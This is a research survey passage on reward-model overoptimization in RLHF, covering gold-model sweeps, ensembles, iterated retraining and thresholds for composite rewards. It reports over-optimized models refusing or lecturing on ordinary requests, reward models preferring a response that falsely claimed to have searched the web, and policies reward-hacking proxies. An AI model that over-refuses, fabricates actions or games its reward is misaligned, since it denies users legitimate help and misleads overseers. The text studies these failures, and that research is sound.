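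These results may not extend to long answers, where a model can drop or hedge many more claims. No human-rated curve shows a factuality reward turning harmful, or the score at which hedging or omission begins to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that a reward for helpfulness can work against factuality. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the reward models' most confident mistakes were about honesty. In one example, the first response admitted not knowing the answer and suggested a web search, while the second was polished, claimed to have done the search, and contained subtle errors. The reward models scored the second much higher. Because humans wrote both responses for the test, the example shows a weakness that training could exploit, but not how much training that would take.

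### Safety

Too much optimization for safety makes a model refuse or lecture when it should help. Bai and colleagues ran into this early in their project, when many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness.

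They supported this by comparing the reward model's scores for the policy's responses with those for its training data. On prompts meant to provoke harmful behavior, the policy's average score was in the upper tail of the training scores, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On ordinary requests for help, the average was well within the usual range. No single stopping time would have suited both harmlessness and helpfulness. But the diagnosis relied on the reward model's scores and on reading the outputs, not on human ratings of harmlessness at successive checkpoints.

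Bai and colleagues attribute the behavior to how they collected the data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful of two responses. "I can't answer that" is almost never the more harmful one, and it is easy for a model to learn. Because the workers marked only bad responses, the data contained little about good responses to harmful requests, such as explaining the problem with the request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the behavior.

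A follow-up later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), supplied the missing curve of human ratings by having crowdworkers compare versions of several assistants from different points in training. For the assistant trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harmlessness, the harmlessness rating fell late in training. This time the researchers had told workers to prefer the more thoughtful and open response over the more evasive one when both were equally harmless. They suspect that the assistant had been growing more evasive because its reward model had learned from older data that favored evasion.

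A separate model, trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, scored the same assistant as steadily less harmful throughout training. Whether harmlessness peaks can therefore depend on what raters are asked. An assistant that refuses more will rarely lose when raters judge only which response does less harm, but a peak appears when they also count evasiveness against a response. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the researchers also changed their supplier of crowdworkers and didn't have people rate the same checkpoints under the old instructions. The human-rated curve is also for a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so there is still no such curve for a reward model that scores only safety.

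*Constitutional AI* reports two more findings that matter for setting a safety threshold. An assistant trained only for helpfulness also became less harmless late in training, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests. Optimizing for another component can therefore lower human-rated safety. When the researchers replaced human judgments of harm with a language model's, too much training made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to assure people that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its responses to provocative prompts. The paper gives examples of this behavior but no ratings.

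### Predicting the curve before optimizing

If rating outputs at every checkpoint costs too much, rating some ordinary outputs once might be enough to predict the effects of optimization. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, tested this on existing collections of human-rated summaries, translations and stories.

For the main tests, they imitated optimization by reweighting a fixed pool of texts instead of generating new ones. Each text got a weight proportional to $e^{tr}$, where r is its proxy score. At t = 0 all texts count equally, and a larger t shifts weight toward higher-scoring texts. The ideal KL-penalized policy from the previous section reweights its responses the same way. The human gain is the weighted average human rating minus the plain average, and the KL between the weighted and unweighted pools,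 D, measures the strength of optimization.

For small D, Choi and colleagues prove that the gain is approximately

$$\text{gain}(D) \approx A\sqrt{D} + B D$$

with

$$A = \sqrt{2}\; \mathbb{E}[\bar{J} Z], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}[\bar{J} Z^2] - \tfrac{2}{3}\, \mathbb{E}[\bar{J} Z]\, \mathbb{E}[Z^3]$$

Here Z is a text's proxy score in standard deviations from the mean, and $\bar{J}$ is its human rating minus the average rating. A is positive when texts with higher scores are rated higher on average. B bends the curve, and its first term is negative when texts with extreme scores, high or low, are rated below average. The second term corrects for skewed scores, since shifting weight toward a few very high-scoring texts increases KL more.

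The method needs at least two human ratings of every text, because single ratings are noisy. In most of the tests, one person's rating served as the proxy and the average of the others as true quality. If the same rating had served as both, selecting for high ratings would have favored texts that the rater overrated, and those errors would have counted as real gains. When the proxy is a reward model or an automated judge, all the human ratings can go toward measuring true quality. On the summaries, a second expert rating cut the average error in B from 0.062 to 0.043.

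Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts, predicted the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits. The table below shows the results at D = 0.10, the largest value in the main tests. Each row uses its own rating scale.

| Texts and proxy | Average human gain | Average error of the prediction | Average error without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one person's rating | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
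| Summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations, one person's rating | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories, one person's rating | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The predictions were good, with errors between 4% and 17% of the gain. But the texts used for prediction and testing could come from the same prompts and systems, which makes the test easier. More flexible statistical methods did about equally well with the same data.

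The formula has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, so a peak can be calculated from it in the same way. Choi and colleagues warn against treating a negative B as evidence of a downturn, because it only means that the gain is starting to level off. The coefficients from the earlier best-of-n example, A = 1 and B = −0.2, put the peak at more than 60 times the largest KL they checked, D = 0.10. At that KL, the B term would change the predicted gain by only about 6%, so the data there are little help in locating the peak. In their experiments, between 25% and 53% of the uncertainty intervals for B included zero, and the curve has no peak if B is zero.

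Even mild optimization, such as choosing the better of two responses (a KL of about 0.19), falls outside the tested range. Of the 2,101 best-of-n settings examined, four were within that range.

Real training was also harder to predict than reweighting. Choi and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on one reward model's preferences and used a second reward model instead of people to measure the result. At an average KL of 0.04, the gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved. The prediction was off by 0.017 on average, while a prediction of no gain would have been off by 0.021. The method can help a designer decide whether gentle optimization against a proxy is worth trying, but it can't find the proxy point.

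### How many labels a peak requires

Locating the peak therefore still takes ratings at several checkpoints, and the number needed is a matter of statistics. Suppose people compare a checkpoint's responses with those of a fixed reference model, and the checkpoint wins a share p of n independent comparisons. The standard error of the win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 comparisons and a 60% win rate, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 65%. A neighboring checkpoint with a true win rate of 57% could easily have a higher measured win rate.

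To tell two win rates apart reliably, each checkpoint needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

comparisons. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 57%, the answer is about 4,200 comparisons at each checkpoint.

The squared difference in the denominator is what makes a flat peak expensive. Near its top, a smooth curve looks like a parabola, so halving the distance to the peak cuts the difference in quality to a quarter and multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 16. In this invented example, the win rate peaks at 60%:

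| Distance from the proxy point, in reward-model units | Win rate | Comparisons needed at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48% | 270 |
| 0.4 | 57% | 4,200 |
| 0.2 | 59.25% | 67,000 |

A few hundred comparisons can rule out a badly wrong estimate, but locating the threshold to within 0.2 would take more comparisons at one checkpoint than the roughly 65,000 that Stiennon and colleagues collected in their whole project. But an error of 0.2 would lower the win rate here by less than one percentage point. Even at the middle row's precision, five checkpoints for each of three components would take 63,000 comparisons.

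Real labels contain mistakes, which this calculation ignores. If one label in ten is wrong, true win rates of 60% and 57% are measured as 58% and 55.6%, and the requirement rises from 4,200 to about 6,700. Optimization may also make labeling harder. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 70% of the time on pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, but only 60% of the time on pairs from a model trained with the reward model, though the second figure is uncertain by about six points.

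Several ratings of the same response aren't independent either. Roit and colleagues' margin of 5.6 points for factuality at the strongest setting matches a calculation that treats 300 ratings of 100 summaries as 300 independent observations. If ratings of the same summary had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth only 150 independent observations, and the margin would be about 8 points. The differences they report would still be clear with that margin, but a three-point difference near a peak would not.

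Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer ratings than comparing each with a reference model. Under the preference formula that reward models use, a checkpoint that beats the reference 60% of the time should beat one that wins 57% of the time in about 53% of direct comparisons. Detecting that lead takes about 2,100 direct comparisons, or about 8,400 in total if each checkpoint is compared with the reference. Raters should see both checkpoints' responses to the same prompt, and the prompts should vary as much as possible, because 2,100 ratings on a few dozen prompts would mostly show how the checkpoints perform on those prompts.

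## Sweeps of one reward model against a gold model

Replacing the raters with a gold model removes most of this cost. If the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 2,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.02. Most studies of overoptimization follow the procedure Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022.

### The procedure

1. Choose a large reward model as the gold model and freeze it.
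2. Have the starting policy write two responses to each of many prompts. Score both with the gold model and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.
3. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on the marked pairs. Its training data contain only the winner of each pair, without the gold scores.
4. Optimize against the proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, until well past the expected peak. Save checkpoints along the way.
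5. At each checkpoint, sample responses to held-out prompts and average their proxy scores and their gold scores.
6. Find the checkpoint with the highest average gold score. The average proxy score there is the proxy point.

Best-of-n allows a shortcut in steps 4 and 5. The experimenter draws one large batch of N responses to a prompt and sorts them by proxy score, lowest first. The expected gold score for any smaller n is then a weighted average of the gold scores in the batch. The response in position k gets the weight

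$$w_k = \binom{k-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

which is the chance that it has the highest proxy score among n responses picked at random from the batch. With N = 4 and n = 2, the top response gets a weight of 3/6, the next 2/6 and the third 1/6. Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut. Each run gives one path, and a second run with a different random seed may peak somewhere else.

### The 2022 experiments

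Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on following instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two smaller proxies were dropped because they ranked pairs barely better than chance. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept 10% of these for validation. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. Best-of-n sampling used values of n up to 60,000, and most reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

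The researchers put the proxies on a common scale by shifting each one's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the scores so that the implied preference probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible.

Besides peaking later, larger proxies reached higher gold scores. More training data also helped, but only if the comparisons were new. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times reduced it to 0.684 and didn't improve the gold score after optimization, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and gave a much better gold score.

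Policy size mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher level and gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A sweep on a small policy might therefore indicate how far a larger one can safely move from its starting point, although two sizes are weak evidence.

Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given KL, so it worked like early stopping, but it did raise the proxy score. The gold score therefore peaks at a higher proxy score when training includes a KL penalty. Constrained training with negative KL as the task reward applies similar pressure, so a threshold from a sweep without a penalty could be too low for it. Gao and colleagues warn that their penalty results may depend heavily on training settings, and none of the later studies below tested whether such a threshold is too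 low.

They also warned that their trends might not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were not. Models have become far more capable since 2022, but none of the follow-ups below used a policy with more than about 7 billion parameters.

### Noisy labels and ensembles

The 2022 experiments always labeled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, whereas human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the procedure with 25% of the labels flipped. It used openly available models: a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

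They mainly studied ensembles, training five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500 did not overoptimize the lowest score or the penalized average, even with noisy labels, but it did overoptimize the plain average when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score or the penalized average delayed the decline in gold score, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which greatly reduced performance.

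These gains have not carried over to every setting. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. After training with an ensemble of three proxies and a penalty for disagreement among them, its summaries beat human-written ones only 6% of the time according to the gold model, compared with 16% for the starting policy and 21% for a policy trained on a single proxy. Using larger proxies in the ensemble didn't help.

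An ensemble also needs its own sweep. The lowest of five scores is on average below any one member's score, so a proxy point measured on a single member would be too high a target for the ensemble.

### Why a proxy point expires

Developers often collect new preferences and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model and optimized a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

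In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive in that range if each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The best method was to train each proxy on the data from all rounds so far and restart the policy each time.

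Continuing from the previous round's policy worked badly. Once that policy had overoptimized, training it against a better reward model didn't repair the damage, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies improved results steadily on average, but it didn't fix the worst runs either.

A threshold from one round doesn't apply to the next, partly because each new proxy has its own arbitrary zero point. Subtracting the original policy's average score fixes this, but the proxy's errors also change between rounds. The new training data include responses from a policy that had learned to exploit the old proxy. A proxy trained on them rates such responses more accurately, so the policy can usually raise its score further before quality falls. Different errors may then cause the fall, and finding the new peak requires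 a new sweep.

The old threshold would remain valid if retraining left the reward model unchanged. Wolf and colleagues connect this case to performative stability. A reward model is performatively stable if optimizing a policy against it and then refitting it to that policy's outputs gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining provably converges to a stable model under certain conditions, including that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, so developers can't count on the threshold to stabilize after enough rounds of retraining.

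Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions drifted apart again at high KL, even in later rounds when their averages were close. A constraint on the average score would not detect this drift.

Repeating the sweep after every retraining takes a lot of compute. Four rounds took about 35 hours per random seed on one A100 GPU with a policy of only 410 million parameters, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 more hours. A designer with three components would need a new sweep for each one whenever its reward model changed.

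### Training to a threshold found by repeated sweeps

Most of these researchers plotted gold scores to compare training methods and didn't need a threshold. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed one in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* because they used constrained training as a baseline for their own method. They replaced the automatic metrics used by Moskovitz and colleagues with a single learned reward model. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labeled 30,000 pairs, which they used to train proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy had 7 billion parameters.

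To find the proxy point, they trained a policy without a KL penalty, plotted its gold score, and noted where the score began to fall. They did this several times and kept the most conservative proxy point so that the constrained run would not overoptimize. They then trained with that value as an exact target for the average proxy score and with negative KL as the task reward. The paper doesn't report the number of sweeps, the spread between them, or the threshold itself.

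The spread matters because the lowest of several estimates depends on how many there are. If peaks from different runs follow a normal distribution, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. A threshold set at the lowest peak therefore tends to fall as sweeps are added, whereas an average would settle. The next run could also peak below that threshold. If it behaves like the earlier ones, the chance of this is one in four after three runs and one in eleven after ten.

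In the constrained run, the proxy score stayed near the threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to identify where overoptimization begins. They also found the method unstable, with response lengths varying unpredictably during training.

This is a problem for the approach, since a threshold is useful only if holding the score there also holds quality roughly steady. Many different policies have the same average proxy score, and a constrained run can move among them after it reaches its target. The run also had a KL term, which the sweeps lacked, and this pulled it along a different path. But the result could also come from an implementation detail. The researchers replaced the smooth function that normally limits the Lagrange multiplier with a hard cutoff, because their runs had few steps and the multiplier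 reacted too slowly. A multiplier that overshoots and undershoots would also make quality wander. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and people seldom tune a baseline as carefully as the method they propose.

### Ranking accuracy during training

Gold scores can also be used to check how well a proxy ranks the responses that the policy is currently writing. Dai and colleagues divided these into "supported" responses, in which every word is reasonably likely at its position according to a model of the proxy's training data, and "unsupported" responses, in which at least one word is not. They paired each response with one from the starting policy and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. Across three runs, the two models agreed on 72–76% of the supported pairs, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58–62% of the unsupported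 pairs. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

Ono and colleagues measured agreement on pairs in which the current policy wrote both responses, which is a harder test. In their summarization task with 1-billion-parameter models, the proxy's accuracy fell toward 50% as KL grew, and the gold score peaked at a KL of about 100. The policy's win rate against human-written summaries peaked at 56% and had fallen to 21% by the end, a 35-point drop that a correctly placed stopping point would have avoided.

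Their own method reduces the influence of responses whose rating is fragile. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt and less likely if it scores below. For each response, the method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would reverse this effect. The smaller that change, the lower the response's weight in training, and the most fragile responses get a negative weight. A setting q fixes the share of responses with negative weights. The table gives the proxy's accuracy, averaged over training, and the final win rate.

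| Method | Pythia 1B: proxy accuracy | Pythia 1B: final win rate | Qwen2.5 1.5B: proxy accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B: final win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.9% | 21.0% | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| q = 0.1 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
| q = 0.2 | 60.3% | 30.1% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| q = 0.3 | 62.1% | 49.8% | 69.3% | 63.7% |
| q = 0.4 | 62.8% | 60.0% | 71.0% | 60.1% |
| q = 0.5 | 64.6% | 53.4% | 71.7% | 53.6% |

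Accuracy was again a poor guide to quality. With the Pythia model, going from standard training to q = 0.1 raised accuracy by almost eight points but did not change the win rate. With the Qwen model, accuracy rose with each row down the table while the win rate fell. This is likely because holding a policy close to familiar responses keeps its reward model accurate but leaves the policy less room to improve.

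### Errors that the gold model shares

A sweep locates the peak of the gold score, which may differ from the peak of true quality. The gold model labeled the proxy's training data, so the proxy also learns the gold model's mistakes. When training exploits a mistake that both models make, both scores go up.

Suppose the gold score along a run is $2s - 0.4s^2$, where s is the average proxy score. It peaks at s = 2.5. Now suppose the gold model overrates long answers, and training lengthens them enough to inflate the gold score by 0.4s. True quality is then $1.6s - 0.4s^2$, which peaks at s = 2.0. The threshold would be half a point too high, and the sweep would not reveal the error. More checkpoints or random seeds would only estimate the wrong peak more precisely. Flipping labels at random, as Coste and colleagues did, simulates disagreement between people but not a bias that people share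 or that the gold model has.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. They add that reward models may be too similar to each other for the results to carry over to human judgment. Some later gold models are further removed from people. Dai's team, for example, trained theirs on UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from GPT-4.

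Grading with a second judge partly checks the gold model. Ono and colleagues had two other language models grade their final summarization policies. The win rate for standard training was 21% according to the original gold model, 29% according to GPT-4.1 Nano and 13% according to Gemma 3. For their own method, it was 60%, 79% and 44%, respectively. All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, so the comparison between methods looks reliable. But these grades cover only the end of training, and a proxy point depends on the order of checkpoints within a run.

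The procedure has another gap when applied to component reward models. In a standard sweep, the gold model both defines quality and labels the proxy's training data, so quality can fall only because the proxy learned imperfectly or had too few examples. A helpfulness model is trained on judgments of helpfulness, but true quality also includes factuality and safety. If the most helpful-sounding answers are less accurate or more dangerous, even a perfect helpfulness model can have a proxy point. To find it, the experimenter has to score checkpoints for overall quality, using a gold model that did not label the helpfulness data.

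## Sweeping two reward models together

Sweeping the components of a composite reward one at a time can give the wrong thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues examined this problem in what they believe was the first study of overoptimization with composite rewards. They trained on two components separately, fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores, and used the two scores at its highest point as the thresholds.

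### The dialogue task

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its task was to write the next line of an everyday conversation from the preceding lines. The conversations came from the DailyDialog dataset, which supplied about 35,000 examples for training and 3,000 each for validation and testing.

Both components compared GPT-2's line with the reference, the line that came next in the transcript. METEOR, an automatic metric, scores the match in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other component was a classifier that sorts lines by intent, such as informing, asking or directing. A line scored 1 if its intent matched the reference's and 0 if it didn't, so an average intent score of 0.48 means 48% of lines matched.

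Neither component was trained on human judgments of quality, and a sensible reply can score badly if it differs from what the original speaker said. In one test conversation, a patient complains of a sore throat and a headache, and the doctor proposes an examination. The reference reply is "Ok, go ahead." One trained model instead generated a question about fever, which scored 0 for intent.

### The evaluation score

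In place of human ratings, Moskovitz and colleagues averaged six other automatic metrics. Three are lexical and measure overlap with the reference: SacreBLEU, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. The other three measure diversity: the number of three-word sequences that occur only once, the number of different three-word sequences, and the length of the longest reply. The researchers rescaled each metric so that the lowest value in any of the single-component runs became 0 and the highest became 1. They then calculated

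$$\text{evaluation score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_{\text{SacreBLEU}} + x_{\text{ROUGE-2}} + x_{\text{BLEU}}}{3} + \frac{x_{\text{once}} + x_{\text{different}} + x_{\text{longest}}}{3}\right)$$

A checkpoint with rescaled lexical scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and diversity scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would get (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65.

They chose this score so that both components would show overoptimization, in line with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. They say they did not intend the score to model human preferences, so the rise and fall in their plots is not evidence that training on METEOR or intent eventually makes conversation worse. Because the score peaks, it is still a reasonable way to test whether a method can find the peak.

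The sample replies show how far the score is from human judgment. When a speaker says a university rejected them, one model generates a question about whether something happened, which scores 0.62. Another generates an incoherent reply about a place not being big enough "to be a professor", which scores 0.66.

The formula also weights its measures oddly. SacreBLEU is a standardized version of BLEU, so in effect one measure receives a third of the total weight. In later runs on the same task, BLEU stayed between roughly 0.0024 and 0.0034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling stretches even this small range to run from 0 to 1, so tiny changes in BLEU can count as much as large changes in diversity. Because METEOR also rewards overlap with the reference, raising it probably raises the lexical half of the score directly. The METEOR peak would then be the point at which lost diversity outweighs the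 gain in overlap.

### From ten runs to one surface

The procedure had two phases. The first located the thresholds:

1. Train GPT-2 on one component alone, without a KL penalty. The researchers did this with five random seeds for METEOR and five for intent.
2. Measure the average METEOR score, the average intent score and the evaluation score at intervals during each run. With 20 measurements per run, ten runs give 200 points.
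3. Fit a polynomial of degree 10 that predicts the evaluation score from the two component scores.
4. Hide the parts of the surface with too few measurements nearby.
5. Take the highest point that remains.

The second phase was constrained training with that point's coordinates as the thresholds.

For an average intent score a and an average METEOR score b, the polynomial in step 3 is

$$f(a, b) = \sum_{j + k \le 10} c_{jk}\, a^j b^k$$

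Least squares chooses the coefficients $c_{jk}$ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured evaluation scores. For step 4, the researchers used kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped bump on every measurement and adds them up. They hid the surface wherever the estimated density fell below 50 per square unit, a rule they call purely heuristic.

In the single-component runs, the evaluation score rose and then fell as the component's score increased. It did the same as KL increased, all within a KL of about 2. The highest point of the fitted surface differed from the pair of separate peaks. For constrained training, Moskovitz and colleagues used thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. Their paper marks the separate peaks on plots but doesn't print the values, so it doesn't report how far the highest point was from the separate peaks.

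### Why one component moves another's peak

A small example shows how correlation between components can produce such a shift. Suppose true quality depends on the average scores x and y of two components:

$$Q = 20 - (x - 3)^2 - (y - 3)^2$$

Both scores start at 0, and quality is highest when both equal 3. Now train on x alone, and suppose that each point gained in x moves y by ρ points, so that y = ρx. Quality along this run peaks at

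$$x_{\text{peak}} = \frac{3(1 + \rho)}{1 + \rho^2}$$

The example is symmetric, so training on y alone gives the same peak for y. The last column shows the quality if constrained training then brings each score to the peak found by training on it alone.

| Change in y per point of x (ρ) | Separate peak of each component | Quality with both scores at their separate peaks |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 |
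| 0 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 19.3 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 20.0 |

With ρ = 0.5, y is only 1.5 when x reaches 3. Raising x a little further does almost no direct harm and moves y closer to its own best value, so quality keeps improving until x is 3.6. That improvement comes from y, but in the sweep it looks like it comes from x. In a joint run, y has its own weight and can reach 3 without x rising further, so a threshold of 3.6 for x is too high.

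The error is larger when the components conflict. With ρ = −0.5, every gain in x lowers y, so quality stops improving when x is only 1.2. A helpfulness model and a safety model that disagree about refusals could behave this way. Thresholds from separate sweeps would then keep both scores far below their best values, assuming joint training can reach those values.

The value of ρ depends on how the two scores vary together across responses. Let X and Y be the scores of a single response to a given prompt. Suppose optimization gives each response a weight proportional to $e^{tX}$, as in the ideal KL-penalized policy described earlier. As t increases, the average of X rises at a rate equal to its variance, and the average of Y changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two scores. The change in y per point of x is therefore

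$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Both quantities depend on the current policy's responses, so the slope can change during training. Two components that are uncorrelated on the starting model's responses may become correlated later, so measuring the correlation once before training isn't enough to predict how far the peaks will move.

A shift can also occur without correlation. Suppose y stays at 0 throughout the run on x, but quality includes an extra term, −(x − 3)(y − 3), which lets a surplus in one component partly make up for a shortage in the other. The best pair is still x = 3 and y = 3, but quality in the run on x alone now peaks at x = 4.5.

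Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift they observed to correlation. But they studied only one pair of components and did not report how strongly the scores were correlated, so their result can't rule out an interaction of this second kind. The practical advice is the same either way, because separate sweeps can miss the best pair of thresholds. To identify the cause, an experimenter would need to vary the correlation while keeping the definition of quality fixed.

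### Whether ten runs can determine the surface

A polynomial of degree 10 in two variables has 66 coefficients. Two hundred measurements may not be enough to determine all of them, because the measurements lie along a few training paths that all begin at the same policy. Along a straight line, a degree-10 polynomial has 11 free coefficients. If all the METEOR runs followed one straight line and all the intent runs followed another, the data would determine 11 + 11 − 1 = 21 combinations of coefficients, since the lines share their starting point. The other 45 would remain undetermined, however many measurements the researchers took along those lines.

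Real paths bend and vary somewhat between seeds, so the data do constrain the other coefficients. But much of that information comes from small differences between seeds, which are partly noise. These coefficients also matter most for the question at hand. If training on one component left the other's score unchanged, the two lines would run parallel to the axes, and the undetermined terms would be exactly the ones that contain both scores, which describe how the components interact.

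Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the highest point of the surface was not on any training path. It is in the corner where both scores are high, which runs on a single component are unlikely to reach. The mask gives only limited protection, because wide bumps can bridge a gap between two sets of paths and make an empty region look well covered. The paper gives the density cutoff but not the width of the bumps. Choosing the highest point of a noisy fit also favors places where the errors are positive, so the predicted score there is likely to be too high.

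The researchers later refitted the surface with only 10 and then 5 measurements per run. It kept its basic shape, and the maximum stayed in the same corner. But five measurements from each of ten runs make 50 points, fewer than the 66 coefficients, so infinitely many degree-10 polynomials fit them equally well. In that case, common least-squares software returns the solution with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smooth, and this may account for some of the stability. The smaller samples also came from the same ten runs, so they don't show whether ten new runs would put the maximum in the same place.

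The best evidence for the joint maximum comes from using it to set training thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues ran constrained training with the joint thresholds and again with the separate peaks, and the joint thresholds led to higher evaluation scores. The surface was therefore useful in a region that none of the original runs had reached. But this test used the same artificial evaluation score. It also compared only two pairs of thresholds, so a third pair could be better than both.

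They could have filled in the missing region with runs they already had. To compare fairly with ordinary training, they had tried ten weightings of METEOR and intent. Those runs pushed up both scores at once, so some probably passed closer to the joint maximum. The runs included a KL penalty, unlike the sweep, but they would still have provided a check on the fitted surface.

### Three, four and five components

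Each new component adds only five single-component runs, but the number of coefficients grows much faster. The last column of the table gives the number of constrained runs needed to try every combination of five threshold values per component, with one seed per combination.

| Components | Single-component runs | Measurements, at 20 per run | Coefficients at degree 10 | Coefficients at degree 2 | Runs for a full grid |
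|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 66 | 6 | 25 |
| 3 | 15 | 300 | 286 | 10 | 125 |
| 4 | 20 | 400 | 1,001 | 15 | 625 |
| 5 | 25 | 500 | 3,003 | 21 | 3,125 |

Three components leave barely one measurement per coefficient, and four require more than twice as many coefficients as there are measurements, so the polynomial for four can't be determined even if the runs cover the space well.

A full grid avoids the polynomial but takes far more compute. Each GPT-2 run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 GPU. At that rate, a grid for three components would take 1,000 to 1,250 GPU-hours, and a grid for five would occupy a single GPU for about three years. Larger policies would take even longer. Some combinations could be skipped because the policy can't reach them, as Moskovitz and colleagues found when they paired a very high METEOR threshold with a very low intent threshold.

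A degree-2 surface is a compromise that needs fewer runs. It has a single peak and one interaction term for each pair of components. Runs on single components may give little information about those terms, but adding runs on an equal mixture of each pair would provide it. With five seeds for every single component and every pair, the total is 30 runs for three components, 50 for four and 75 for five. However, a quadratic can't represent a second peak, and it can be badly wrong if quality falls much faster on one side of the peak than on the other. It is safest to fit it only to checkpoints near the expected maximum.

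Moskovitz's team tried a third component, BLEU, but only with their method for searching within one training run. They did not fit a surface over all three scores.

### Joint sweeps with learned reward models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a joint sweep of learned reward models for helpfulness, factuality and safety. Moskovitz and colleagues called for tests in more domains and with more components. The closest follow-up is a baseline experiment in which Dai and colleagues swept a single learned reward model. A related question is how multi-objective reward models, which score several attributes of each response, are connected to reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) noted that nobody had examined this.

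Learned components may affect each other's peaks. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness, or on both. The helpfulness model did best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness model did better on tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful, including a factuality test. A safety component may therefore carry information about factuality. If so, training on either a safety or a factuality component would move the other's score. The models trained on both objectives often did worse than the specialized ones, which suggests that the objectives also interfere with each other. Like other accuracy tests run before training, these tests can't locate a proxy point.

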